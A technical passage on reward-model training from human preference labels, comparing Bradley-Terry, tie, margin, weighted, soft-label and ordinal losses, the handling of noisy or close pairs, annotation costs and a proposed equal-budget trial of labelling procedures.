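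Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the network has to combine evidence from many pairs. If 240 different pairs each differ by a useful caution, the network can learn that such cautions are worth about 0.32, even though each label has a 42% chance of being wrong. This requires the network to detect what the pairs have in common. If a difference appears in only ten pairs, the network won't be able to distinguish it from noise.

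Experiments with random errors broadly support this defence. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the pairs in four public datasets. Their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, and the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. As in Wu's experiment with swapped labels, the damage is larger than it looks, because guessing is right half the time. A model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

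Random errors are also a bigger problem for close pairs. If 30% of labels are swapped, a 90% preference becomes 66% and a 58% preference becomes 53.2%. The better response stays ahead in both cases, but confirming this in the second case takes about 1,500 labels instead of 240.

### When more labels make it worse

The defence works only for errors that go in both directions. Suppose 30% of annotators don't read the responses and either click at random or pick the shorter one, which in the paracetamol pair is the one without the caution. The next table compares the results for that pair and for a clearer pair in which the better response is also longer.

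| What the 30% do | Share for the caution | Fitted gap | Fitted gap on a 92% pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read properly | 58.0% | 0.32 | 2.44 |
| Click at random | 55.6% | 0.22 | 1.35 |
| Pick the shorter response | 40.6% | −0.38 | 0.59 |

Random clicking shrinks the gap between the responses in both pairs but leaves them in the right order. Picking the shorter response leaves the clear pair in the right order but reverses the close one. With 100 labels, the 95% interval for the share favoring the response with the caution runs from 31% to 50%, so a developer might still suspect an even split. With 1,000 labels, it runs from 38% to 44%, and the reward model learns with some confidence that the caution makes a response worse.

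A loss can correct for a rater's habit only if it includes a term for that habit. The position term b corrects for favouring one side. A similar term for the difference in length would correct for choosing by length, but it would also remove any real preference for fuller answers, because the votes alone can't separate the two. The developer could instead measure the length habit with padded versions of responses and fix the length term at that value.

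### Losses for richer answers

Ties are the simplest addition. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model with a threshold, η (eta), that the difference must exceed before anyone declares a winner:

P(A better) = σ(s − η)

P(B better) = σ(−s − η)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A better) − P(B better)

The loss is the negative log probability of the annotator's answer. Of the 200 annotators, 104 preferred the caution, 52 preferred the other response and 44 had no preference. The formulas fit these counts exactly with a score gap of s = 0.56 and η = 0.48. Discarding the ties would give a gap of 0.69, and counting each tie as half a vote for each response would give 0.53. In this loss, a tie is evidence that the scores are close, so training on it moves them closer together.

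Graded answers allow more choices. Suppose that 100 annotators judge the paracetamol pair and all of them answer "slightly better", 58 for the caution and 42 for the other response. These are the gaps that five losses would settle on:

| Loss | Formula | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, ignoring the grade | −log σ(s) | 0.32 |
| Margin, with m = 1 for "slightly" | −log σ(s − m) | 0.59 |
| Weighted, with m = 1 for "slightly" | −m log σ(s) | 0.32 |
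| Soft label, with z = 0.75 for "slightly" | −z log σ(s) − (1 − z) log σ(−s) | 0.16 |
| Ordinal, with boundaries at 0 and ±1 | −log [σ(upper − s) − σ(lower − s)] | 0.08 |

In the first four rows, s is the score of the response the annotator chose minus the score of the other. All five losses lead to a higher score for the response with the caution, but the largest gap is seven times the smallest. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, which is true when a developer uses it to pick the best of several responses. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gap also matters, because training weighs the reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A language model will drift further to add cautions if they raise the reward by 0.59 than if they raise it by 0.08.

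The margin loss, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, trains the reward model to score the chosen response at least m above the rejected one. Common values of m for the three grades are 1, 2 and 3. These margins widen every gap, even on close pairs, and the gap for the 58–42 vote becomes almost twice as large as under the binary loss. Meta also tried a scale that starts at 0 for the weakest grade, "negligibly better", which avoids widening the gaps for that grade.

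*HelpSteer2-Preference* introduced the weighted loss, which in effect counts a "much better" vote three times. If the 42 raters who voted against the caution had all said "much better", they would have counted as 126 votes against 58, for a gap of −0.78. That would be right if the 42 had spotted a dangerous error, but wrong if they just tend to use strong words.

The ordinal loss is the closest to the Thurstonian model of graded answers. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticises margins and weights because neither comes from a model of how people choose a grade. Its method places boundaries between grades along the scale of score differences and learns their positions during training. In the example, a gap of 0.32 would mean that 34% of annotators should call the response with the caution "better" or "much better", and 21% should say this of the other response.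 No annotator gave either response those grades, so the loss treats the uniformly weak answers as evidence of a smaller gap.

Afsharrad and colleagues report that their models predicted the annotators' answer to within one grade in about 85% of held-out cases, which is a lenient test when there are only a few grades. They also prove that the scores and boundaries can grow together without limit if the model fits every training example, so training needs a penalty to prevent this. With enough labels, training can fit separate boundaries for each annotator.

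### Soft labels and ratings

A soft label records a preference as a number between 0 and 1 instead of naming a winner. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, score a tie as 0.5 and "slightly better" as 0.75. They show that offering annotators finer answers can reduce noise. If 80% of annotators choose A and 20% choose B, the labels average 0.8 with a variance of 0.16. If 60% choose A and 40% call it a tie, the average is still 0.8 but the variance is only 0.06. In their experiments, reward models were more accurate when trained on finer labels, and also when a training set of fixed size included some tied pairs.

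The method needs the average label to equal the share of people who prefer the response. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was off by one pound. But averaging doesn't correct errors that everybody makes in the same direction. The condition can also fail without a shared bias, because counting "not sure" as 0.5 pulls the average towards an even split.

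Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the number a definite meaning, but it asks annotators to predict other people's preferences instead of reporting their own.

When several people judge each pair, the soft label can be the share of votes. For the 58–42 split it is 0.58, which brings the gap back to 0.32. Training on each vote separately has the same effect. A majority vote is best avoided because it turns 58–42 into a plain win for the caution. With that label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and nothing in the data on that pair limits the gap.

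Regression works from separate ratings of each response. The reward model predicts the rating itself, and the loss is the squared error:

loss = (r − rating)²

If annotators give the response with the caution an average of 3.7 out of 4 and the other response 3.3, the gap is 0.4 rating points. This gap isn't in Bradley-Terry units, so it doesn't imply a particular share of votes. A rating means something by itself, but ratings can miss small differences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* collected both ratings and preferences on the same pairs, and in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response.

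### What the strength labels add

Training experiments can show whether stated strength is useful, although the audit of HelpSteer3 couldn't show whether it is reproducible. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares the losses on the same prompts and responses, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The scores below are average accuracies on RewardBench, a public test with 2,985 tasks in which the reward model should rank one response above another.

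| Starting point | Binary loss | Margin loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings alone scored 93.0, so regression and Bradley-Terry did about equally well. Using the strength labels as weights added 1.0 to 1.2 points, while using them as margins added at most 0.3. Training on ratings first added another 1.0 to 1.5 points. Extrapolating the model's parameters beyond the end of training then raised the best score to 94.1 without new human judgments.

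With 2,985 tasks and accuracies above 90%, sampling error alone is around half a point, so a 0.3-point difference could easily be chance. The gain from weighting is more convincing because it appeared with both starting points. It was larger, about three points each time, in the category that contrasts good responses with great ones, but GPT-4 produced many of the reference labels there.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, compared three sources of information about strength. Their method ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the model to reproduce the ranking:

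1. Put comparisons into small groups within which the strength signal should mean the same thing, for example all from one annotator.
2. In each group, order the comparisons by strength and add an anchor with a fixed value of 0 at the bottom.
3. Compute the probability of that order by picking the comparisons one at a time, each with a chance proportional to e^s, where s is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.
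4. Use minus the logarithm of that probability as the loss.

For a strong preference with a gap of s = 1.2 and a weak one with s = 0.4, the probability of the right order is [3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49 + 1)] × [1.49 / (1.49 + 1)] = 0.34. Raising either gap makes the anchor more likely to come last, but the strong preference must also rank above the weak one for the order to be right. With a single comparison in the group, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The method uses only the order of the strengths, so it doesn't assume that "much" is three times "slightly".

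The experiments used MultiPref, with 30 runs of each on different splits of the data. On the RewardBench 2 test, ranking by agreement among the four annotators scored 3.0 points higher than the binary loss, and it needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the binary loss. Ranking by how strong annotators said their preference was ("slight" or "clear") gained only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Ranking by response time did poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair.

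A control model trained on random rankings also beat the standard binary model on held-out MultiPref pairs, apparently because the ranking loss reduces overfitting, so some improvements have nothing to do with strength. The control's advantage did not carry over to RewardBench 2, and the 3.0-point gain does seem to come from the annotators. But the binary baseline had no access to the vote counts, so the result doesn't show that ranking is better than training on the vote shares.

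Stated strength may have worked better in *HelpSteer2-Preference* because it was averaged over annotators there. After cleaning, the grades kept for each pair were all in favor of the same response, and their mean is steadier than one person's "slight" or "clear". Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that their method can learn from stated strength only when a group contains different grades, which limited how much of the data it could use.

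### Margins that depend on the prompt

Khorasani and colleagues combined margins with an estimate of how uncertain the feedback on each prompt is. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A response's score is then how much more probable it has become than under the starting model, on a logarithmic scale. Their loss is

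loss = −log σ((s − m) / q)

where m is 1, 2 or 3 for the stated strength and q is a number between 0.5 and 2 that a small network predicts from the prompt. If s is 1.5 and m is 1, a q of 2 reduces the excess of 0.5 to 0.25, and a q of 0.5 raises it to 1. A large q makes the loss less sensitive around the margin, so a comparison on an uncertain prompt has less influence there. The strongest version also divides each response's score by its length, which keeps long responses from dominating.

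The next table shows how often an automatic judge preferred each model's answers to those of ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, counting each tie as half a win.

| Training | Strength labels | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins only | Yes | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| SimPO, with length normalization and one margin for all pairs | No | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| Margins and length normalization | Yes | – | 56.6% |
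| Margins, length normalization and learned q | Yes | 61.5% | 65.3% |

Margins alone improved the small model little or not at all and the large one by about five points. SimPO, which uses no strength labels, did better. The learned q added the most, nearly nine points. It depends partly on the human labels, because Khorasani and colleagues fit q by comparing score differences with the margins. But the headline result of 65.3% is mostly evidence for adapting to the prompt, and provides little evidence about the value of asking annotators for grades.

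The judge was another reward model, and the main results come from one training run per method. Khorasani and colleagues also warn that q may reflect a difficult task or an error in their auxiliary models, as well as disagreement among annotators. A developer with several votes per pair can measure disagreement directly.

### Leaving the close pairs out

Many developers have instead dropped the close pairs. According to Liu and colleagues, the Llama 3 team asked annotators for four grades, then trained only on "significantly better" and "better". *HelpSteer2-Preference* ruled out ties so that annotators would look closely at minor differences, then excluded the 22% of pairs whose average grade rounded to zero. Because of how the grades were averaged, nearly all of these pairs had three "slightly better" votes split two to one. Soft labels would have kept these votes as a 0.67 preference for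 the majority's choice.

The best evidence for dropping close pairs comes from Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to compute the score gap for every pair, and trained a second reward model on the pairs with the largest gaps. They then trained language models with the second reward model, and GPT-4 compared those models' answers to 512 test prompts with the dataset's preferred responses. The table gives the win rates for the best-performing subset of each kind.

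| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps | Share of pairs kept for the last column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

Filtering beat a random subset by 6 to 9 points. Some of its advantage over the full dataset is luck, because the subsets had several chances to score well and the full dataset had only one. Even discarding 40% of the pairs at random appeared to improve Mistral's result by 4.5 points. GPT-4 also disagreed with more than half of the human labels in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, so removing those pairs could be expected to raise the scores GPT-4 gives as a judge.

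On held-out human labels, the filtered reward models were about as accurate as the others. Lin and colleagues emphasise that the filtered models gave the chosen response a higher probability on average, but this number can rise just because the scores are further apart. They explain the benefit of filtering by showing that the loss from a single label is furthest from the ideal loss when preferences are weak. However, the two losses are equal when averaged over the labels annotators might give, so close pairs add noise but no bias as long as the errors are random. There would be a better reason to drop close pairs if annotators shared a habit that pushed their errors in the same direction.

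The filter can't be relied on to remove such habits, though. If annotators favour long responses, the first reward model learns to favour them too and scores responses of very different lengths far apart, so the filter keeps those pairs. The filter removes pairs with similar scores. If the first model hasn't learned that cautions about paracetamol matter, it scores the two responses alike, the filter drops the pair, and the second model can't learn that from the pair either. Lin and colleagues found that results got worse when they kept less than about half the data, and suggest that the reward model had learned too simple a preference.

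Larger models may also need the filter less. Shen and colleagues compared training sets of dissimilar responses with random sets of the same size. The dissimilar sets often helped a model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more. This evidence is only indirect, because responses with similar wording can still differ in quality.

A developer who wants to drop close pairs from the training data should first set some aside and get trustworthy labels for them, from specialists or from many annotators. Testing reward models trained with and without the remaining close pairs on this set would show how much accuracy on close pairs is lost by dropping them. An overall benchmark score could improve while the model gets worse at the distinctions the developer was trying to teach it.

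### What a difference test can contribute

A triangle or tetrad result doesn't show the direction of a difference, because both formulas give the same chance of a correct answer for a d′ of 1 as for a d′ of −1. If a developer used a high tetrad score as a training target and treated the reward model's score gap as d′, the loss would not separate the scores when the gap was zero. At any other gap, it would push them further apart in the order they already had. If the model wrongly scored the response without the caution higher, training would widen that gap.

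The result could still affect how much a label counts. The simplest way is to multiply the binary loss by a weight, w. If annotators sort 30 of 60 sets of four answers correctly, then after a correction for guessing they detect the difference in

w = (30/60 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.25

of the trials. A preference vote between those two checkpoints would then have a weight of 0.25, and a vote between two checkpoints that people can't tell apart would have a weight of 0. The ranking method of Kaufmann and colleagues could use the same results to order the comparisons, with the annotator's choice supplying the direction.

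Weighting by detection is flawed because it would give a high weight to a checkpoint that always uses bullet points and a low weight to one that occasionally omits a warning. It therefore seems safer to use the test only to identify cases where people can't detect any difference. The developer can then replace the forced choices in those cases with a soft label of 0.5. If people can detect a difference, the votes are worth keeping even if they split evenly.

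For single pairs of texts, the informal version of the test is more useful. Suppose the developer asks 100 annotators what differs before they choose. Sixteen mention the caution and prefer the response that has it, while the other 84 miss it and split evenly, so the total is again 58 to 42. If the developer keeps only the votes of people who named the difference, 16 votes remain, all for the caution. This signal is much clearer, but it may overstate how much users prefer the caution, because people who notice a missing warning may also care more about warnings than most users do.

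## Spending a fixed budget and comparing procedures fairly

If a developer keeps only the 16 votes in 100 from people who noticed the caution, each useful vote costs as much as about six ordinary ones. That may still be good value, depending on what an ordinary vote costs and what else the money could buy.

### What a label costs

Annotators spend most of their time reading, so the cost of a label depends mainly on how much text they see. For N judgments,

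cost = pay × [N × (k × R + D) + A × T] / (1 − x)

Here k is the number of responses shown, R is the time to read one, and D is the time to decide. A is the number of annotators whose work the developer keeps, T is the time each spends in training, and x is the share of annotators whom the developer pays but whose work is unusable.

Published costs vary widely. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports paying £9 an hour and spending $416 on labels for 5,000 TikTok comments, about 8 cents per comment. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, which would cost $2.33 at $20 an hour. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* uses a reading speed of 260 tokens a minute and a price of $0.0022 per token, or $34 an hour.

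Discarding work can double the cost of usable labels. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) paid people to classify uses of "they" in Reddit comments and discarded the work of 23 out of 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33. Hartmann's rule kept only the more accurate half of those who passed an attention check, so it would have rejected about half of even a careful group. Students whom Hartmann recruited directly cost $68.75 per 100 labels, but that price was calculated without applying the rule. Only two of the seven students met the same standard, so applying it would raise their price to about $240.

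The next table shows the cost of 1,000 judgments of close pairs, with † marking each assumed figure. Responses are 195 tokens† long, so each takes 45 seconds to read at 260 tokens a minute. Annotators earn $20 an hour†, the developer keeps 20 annotators†, and 20% of those hired† produce unusable work. In the four-response test, annotators see two responses from each of two sources, sort them into pairs and say which pair is better. The aided comparison adds the 18 seconds that Shi and colleagues measured for their lists of linked claims.

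| Procedure | Reading | Deciding | Training per person | Cost of 1,000 judgments | Judgments for $979 | Accuracy needed to match binary choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced binary choice | 90 s | 15 s† | 30 min† | $979 | 1,000 | 64%† |
| Graded choice | 90 s | 20 s† | 45 min† | $1,139 | 791 | 65.7% |
| Four responses | 180 s | 60 s† | 45 min† | $2,042 | 362 | 73.3% |
| Aided comparison | 90 s | 15 s† + 18 s | 45 min† | $1,229 | 707 | 66.6% |

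For binary choice, 1,000 judgments at 105 seconds each take 29.2 hours. Training adds 10 hours, and dividing the total by 0.8 to cover the unusable work gives 49 hours, or $979.

The last column shows how accurate the more expensive labels must be to make up for having fewer of them. The number of labels needed to establish a preference is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the margin over 50%. With 707 judgments instead of 1,000, the margin has to be √(1,000/707) = 1.19 times as large, or 16.6 points instead of 14. Shi and colleagues' tool raised the margin from 11.6 points to 16.3, a factor of 1.4, so it would be worth its price if that result held on other pairs. The column is too strict for graded choice because it leaves out the information in the grades.

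The choice of annotators can matter more than the choice of format. If 56% of the annotators produced unusable work, as in Hartmann's crowd, 1,000 binary labels would cost $1,784, far more than 1,000 aided labels from the better group.

### More labels on each pair, or more pairs

A second label on a pair costs about as much as a label on a new pair, because the second annotator also has to read both responses, and sampling new responses from a model costs almost nothing. So a developer with money for 3,000 labels can buy one label on each of 3,000 pairs or three on each of 1,000.

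Suppose each label is right 64% of the time and annotators err independently. The chance that a majority of three is right is

0.64³ + 3 × 0.64² × 0.36 = 0.705

The last column below gives the total number of labels needed for an 80% chance of establishing a preference that holds across many pairs, such as a preference for added cautions. The calculation uses the same approximation as the difference tests and treats each majority as one vote.

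| Labels per pair | Majority is right | Total labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 77 |
| 3 | 70.5% | 105 |
| 5 | 74.9% | 115 |

Judging the same pair repeatedly makes each label better, but not by enough to make up for labeling fewer pairs. Keeping the vote counts instead of only the majority vote avoids part of the loss, but the reward model is still trained on fewer prompts and fewer kinds of difference.

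Repeats are also less useful when annotators make the same mistakes. If a habit of picking the shorter response lowers accuracy on a pair to 45%, a majority of three is right 43% of the time and a majority of five 41%. In Hartmann's data, the 48 people in the majority vote were right about 70% of the time on average, and each comment had at least 13 votes on average. Thirteen independent votes of that quality would give the right answer about 94% of the time even with only two options, and Hartmann's task had three. The majority was right 86.2% of the time. Some comments were harder, but many people also made the same error, calling "everyone" generic when the instructions said plural. The AI model Kimi K3 was right 94.5% of the time. For questions with a definite answer, such as whether a response contains a given warning, a developer may do better to use an AI system and save the human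 budget for preferences.

#### Training data

For training, the case for collecting judgments on new pairs is fairly strong. Khetan (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly when workers' accuracy exceeds a threshold. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 simulated preference labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless answer, which is close to the error rate in the example. The reward models still improved along the predicted curve as the number of comparisons grew, though the fit was slightly looser and the theory implies that noisy labels require more data.

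Some evidence favours repeat labels. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added errors to a dataset of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples became more important as the error rate rose. This is weaker evidence for repeating labels on close pairs, even though they have high error rates. A digit has one correct class, whereas the two scores in a close pair should be nearly equal anyway, so a wrong label does less harm. When Afsharrad and colleagues replaced half of the labels in HelpSteer2 with random ones, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%, with larger losses on difficult chat and reasoning questions. They kept the number of pairs fixed, so their result shows that noise lowers accuracy but not that repeats are the cheapest remedy.

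A developer might also wonder whether to buy labels for close pairs at all. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that simulated reward models got worse as the share of ambiguous pairs rose, and suggests that filtering such pairs may be necessary. But the simulation made a pair ambiguous by drawing its preference probability at random from between 40% and 60%, whatever the true difference in reward, so many of these pairs differed clearly in reward but had nearly random labels. The experiment therefore supports removing bad labels, but is weak evidence about pairs that are close in quality.

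#### Test sets and checks

Test labels seem like the natural place to spend repeated judgments, because the developer will reuse each label many times. If a test label is right with probability q and its errors are unrelated to the reward model's, a true gap in accuracy between two reward models shrinks by a factor of 2q − 1. When single judgments are right 64% of the time, a 3-point gap looks like 0.8 points, or 1.5 points if each label is the majority of five judgments.

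*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that the best way to find the better of two binary classifiers is to collect single labels on more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. At a fixed budget, it recommends one rating per translation, with the same rater judging every system's version of a text.

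Two papers appear to contradict this, mostly because they measure different things. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons of two models and found that the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than 10 responses per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) reports that 5 to 10 responses are too few for many common measures. In these simulations, the models also give several responses per item, and some of the measures compare whole distributions of answers. Pandita and colleagues found that the measures most sensitive to the distribution gained most from extra raters. A developer who only wants to know which reward model is more accurate can follow Dorner and Hardt, but testing whether a reward model predicts a 58–42 split requires many votes on each pair.

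Repeated labels are also useful when test pairs are scarce, for example when they come from real incidents, and when the absolute score matters. A reward model that is right on 80% of pairs would score only 58% against labels that are right 64% of the time. Checking annotators' self-consistency also requires each annotator to label some pairs more than once.

The value of repeated labels falls quickly. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, used some people's emotion labels to predict another person's label for the same utterance. In three datasets, the second label improved the prediction 32–38% as much as the first. Hiring a more accurate annotator is often a cheaper way to get a trustworthy test label. A pharmacist who is right 92% of the time is as reliable as a majority vote of 23 annotators who are each right 64% of the time. Under the cost model, those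 23 labels cost about $23, while 105 seconds of a pharmacist's time costs $1.75 at $60 an hour†.

### Published comparisons of formats

The most useful comparison comes from research on image quality. Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk (2012), in *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment*, used ten photographs, each with three levels of compression and three of sharpening. People rated images one at a time, rated them alongside the original, chose the better of two, or marked on a continuous scale how much better one was than the other. Everyone repeated the experiment three times on different days.

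The table gives the median figures for the harder of two steps in compression. The last column combines the other two.

| Method | Measurements in 30 minutes | Measurements needed for 80% power | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | 65 | 66 | 30 |
| Rating with the original | 40 | 36 | 27 |
| Forced choice | 170 | 29 | 5 |
| Graded choice | 130 | 48 | 11 |

Forced choice clearly beat both kinds of rating, but its advantage over graded choice is much less certain. Across all the images, the difference in sensitivity was not significant, and on the easier compression step both methods needed 26 measurements. Different people used each method, with only 11 in the paired experiments and 17 in the ratings. Mantiuk and colleagues also used the grades only for neighboring images in the ranking, so they may have discarded some of the information people spent extra time giving. With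 text, reading takes most of the time, so a few more seconds for a grade would matter less.

Storrs, Van Leuven and colleagues (2018) also favour comparison in *Adaptive Paired-Comparison Method for Subjective Video Quality Assessment on Mobile Devices*. In each session, 22 to 24 people judged 30 video clips. Paired comparison produced larger standardised differences between low and medium quality than single ratings did (4.50 against 2.80), and almost none between identical clips judged on two days (0.06 against 0.89). However, the researchers excluded up to four people per condition whose answers fitted the model poorly, which makes the method look better. The method also chooses each comparison clip from a ready-made scale of 50 quality levels, and no such scale exists for text.

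Buchanan and Morrison (1985), in *Measuring Simple Preferences*, asked whether to mix difference tests with preference tests. They compared four paired comparisons with two triangle tests and one paired comparison. Both sessions use eight samples, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The four pairs were up to four times as efficient for estimating preference, and the mixed session was always better for estimating how many people could tell the products apart. These results were calculated rather than measured, on the assumption that people who can't tell the products apart choose at random. Annotators who miss the caution and pick the shorter response would break that assumption. It is still sensible to spend the budget on pairs when the aim is preference labels, and to pay for difference tests only when the question is whether annotators can detect a difference.

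Recent studies of text suggest that the format of the judgment has a modest effect on time. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparing captions produced higher agreement than rating them but was not significantly faster, because reading took up much of the roughly 10 seconds each judgment took. In the study of marked text spans, marking both responses and then choosing took 455 seconds, only 36 seconds (9%) longer than choosing alone. That study had four annotators, so one unusually slow reader could create or hide a gap of that size.

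That study also compared language models trained on the results. Human judges rated the best model trained on rewrites of the disliked passages 169 Elo points higher than one trained on ordinary choices, with an interval from 4 to 247. This is a promising use of annotators' time, but the gain came from training on improved responses that a language model wrote, so it is not evidence that marking passages makes the choices more accurate.

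#### The fuzzy-set study

The largest claims come from the weakest study. In Du (2025), *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, annotators set sliders for how much they supported and opposed each response, and the remainder counted as hesitation. Du reports that this took 38.1 seconds per example, compared with 45.2 for a binary choice and 52.8 for a five-point scale. Du also reports agreement of 0.79 with sliders and 0.67 with binary choice, and that a language model trained on the slider data won 69.9% of comparisons with a baseline instead of 62.3%.

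Each group had only five annotators. If people's average speeds vary by 25%†, the difference between the two groups' average times has a standard error of about 7 seconds, as large as the reported time saving. Setting four sliders took less time than one click, which is surprising, and the paper's explanation, that people find it easier to express uncertainty, is untested.

A worse problem with the agreement figures is that Du's formula for the slider group halves the average distance between annotators. It adds up the distances between every two annotators and divides by k(k − 1), where k is the number of annotators, but there are only half that many pairs. If three annotators fully support a response and two fully oppose it, the formula gives 0.70, although only 40% of the pairs agree. Five people who all leave their sliders in the middle score a perfect 1. A higher score on this measure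 than on ordinary agreement therefore doesn't show that the labels are better. The study may justify a larger test of sliders, but a developer should not plan a budget around its savings.

### A trial with equal spending

None of these experiments compares reward models trained on different kinds of labels for close pairs at equal cost. A trial could do so as follows:

1. **Plant small flaws.** Take responses that a specialist has approved and delete a warning, change a dose or add an irrelevant sentence. In half of the pairs, the flawed version should be the longer one, so that a preference for length gains nothing. Put some flaws in an exact copy and others in a separately written response, because an aid that lines up two texts would make every flaw in a copy obvious.
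2. **Add natural close pairs**, with one response from each of two similar checkpoints. The four-response arm gets two from each. Use the same mixture of planted and natural pairs in every arm, with one label per pair.
3. **Randomise annotators to procedures.** Each person uses only one. Pay by the hour, since paying by the label would push people to rush the slower procedures, and give everyone in an arm the same amount of work, as Riley and colleagues recommend.
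4. **Spend the same amount on each arm**, including training and discarded work. Fix the rule for discarding annotators in advance, and don't use the outcomes to apply it. Report the cost of building the software separately.
5. **Train the reward models** from the same starting model, with the loss for each arm chosen beforehand. For graded choice, also train a version that ignores the grades.
6. **Test on new prompts**, including some kinds of flaw that never appeared in training.

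The main outcome is how often the reward model scores the sound response above the flawed one. The second is its agreement with an independent panel of specialists on natural close pairs. The third is the artifact rate, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores a padded copy above the original.

#### How large it must be

Suppose binary choice leads to 70% accuracy on planted flaws, and the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 73%. If each reward model had its own test pairs, the standard formula gives

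n = [1.96√(2 × 0.715 × 0.285) + 0.842√(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.27)]² / 0.03² ≈ 3,550

test pairs for each model. Testing both models on the same pairs is more efficient, because only the pairs on which one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. If that happens on 20% of pairs†,

n = [1.96√0.20 + 0.842√(0.20 − 0.03²)]² / 0.03² ≈ 1,740

Comparing three procedures with binary choice calls for a stricter threshold, with 2.394 in place of 1.96, and raises this to about 2,320.

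These numbers are enough to show that one trained model is better than another, but not that one *procedure* is better. A different group of annotators using the same procedure would have produced a different model. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports a similar problem in evaluation, where significance required larger budgets once the analysis followed each rater's habits across items. The trial therefore has to train several reward models per arm, each on the labels of a separate group of annotators. With G groups per arm and M test pairs, the standard error of the difference is roughly

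SE = √(2s²/G + 0.20/M)

where s is how much accuracy varies between groups that use the same procedure. If s is 2 points†, a trial with one model per arm has a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however many test pairs it uses. A 3-point difference would then mean very little. With 16 groups and 6,000 test pairs, the standard error falls to 0.91 points, just below the 0.93 required. A pilot should estimate s first, because the number of groups depends heavily on it.

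With 20 annotators† and $2,000 per group, and the same assumptions as in the price table, each arm costs $32,000 and all four cost $128,000:

| Arm | Judgments per group | Judgments per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Forced binary choice | 2,400 | 38,400 |
| Graded choice | 2,127 | about 34,000 |
| Four responses | 975 | 15,600 |
| Aided comparison | 1,902 | about 30,400 |

The planted test pairs need no votes, but a specialist must check that each flaw is real. A panel of three specialists could judge 1,000 natural pairs for about $5,250 at $60 an hour†. Having several specialists judge each pair is worthwhile here because all 64 reward models are scored on the same test. With only 1,000 pairs, the panel's judgments can reliably detect differences of about 5 points, but not 3.

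A developer with less money could drop two arms and compare only aided and binary choice, which takes about 10 groups per arm and $40,000 for the labels. Aided comparison is the best candidate because the accuracy it needs is close to what Shi and colleagues have already found. The four-response test has to make up for collecting fewer than half as many judgments.

#### Which results would favour which procedure

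Binary choice should remain the default if the confidence intervals rule out a 3-point gain for every other procedure. A nonsignificant result alone would leave the question open, particularly if the groups vary more than expected.

Graded choice is the better procedure if its reward models beat both those trained on binary choices and those trained on the same graded labels with the grades removed. If removing the grades makes no difference, any gain over binary choice may come from the extra question making annotators read more carefully, and a cheaper prompt might do the same.

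To be worth using, the four-response test would need to produce a clear gain at equal cost. Higher accuracy per judgment is not enough, since the developer could have spent the money on judging more pairs. If the test finds only flaws that occur throughout a checkpoint's responses, it is suited to comparing checkpoints rather than collecting training labels.

Aided comparison is the better procedure if it raises accuracy on planted flaws by 3 points without raising the artifact rate or lowering agreement with the specialists. The result could easily be mixed, with people catching more missing warnings but also preferring padding more strongly. In that case the developer should use the aid only for facts and warnings. If accuracy improves only when the two responses are identical except for the planted flaw, the aid is mostly helping people find edits, and it may help little when a model wrote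 the two responses separately.
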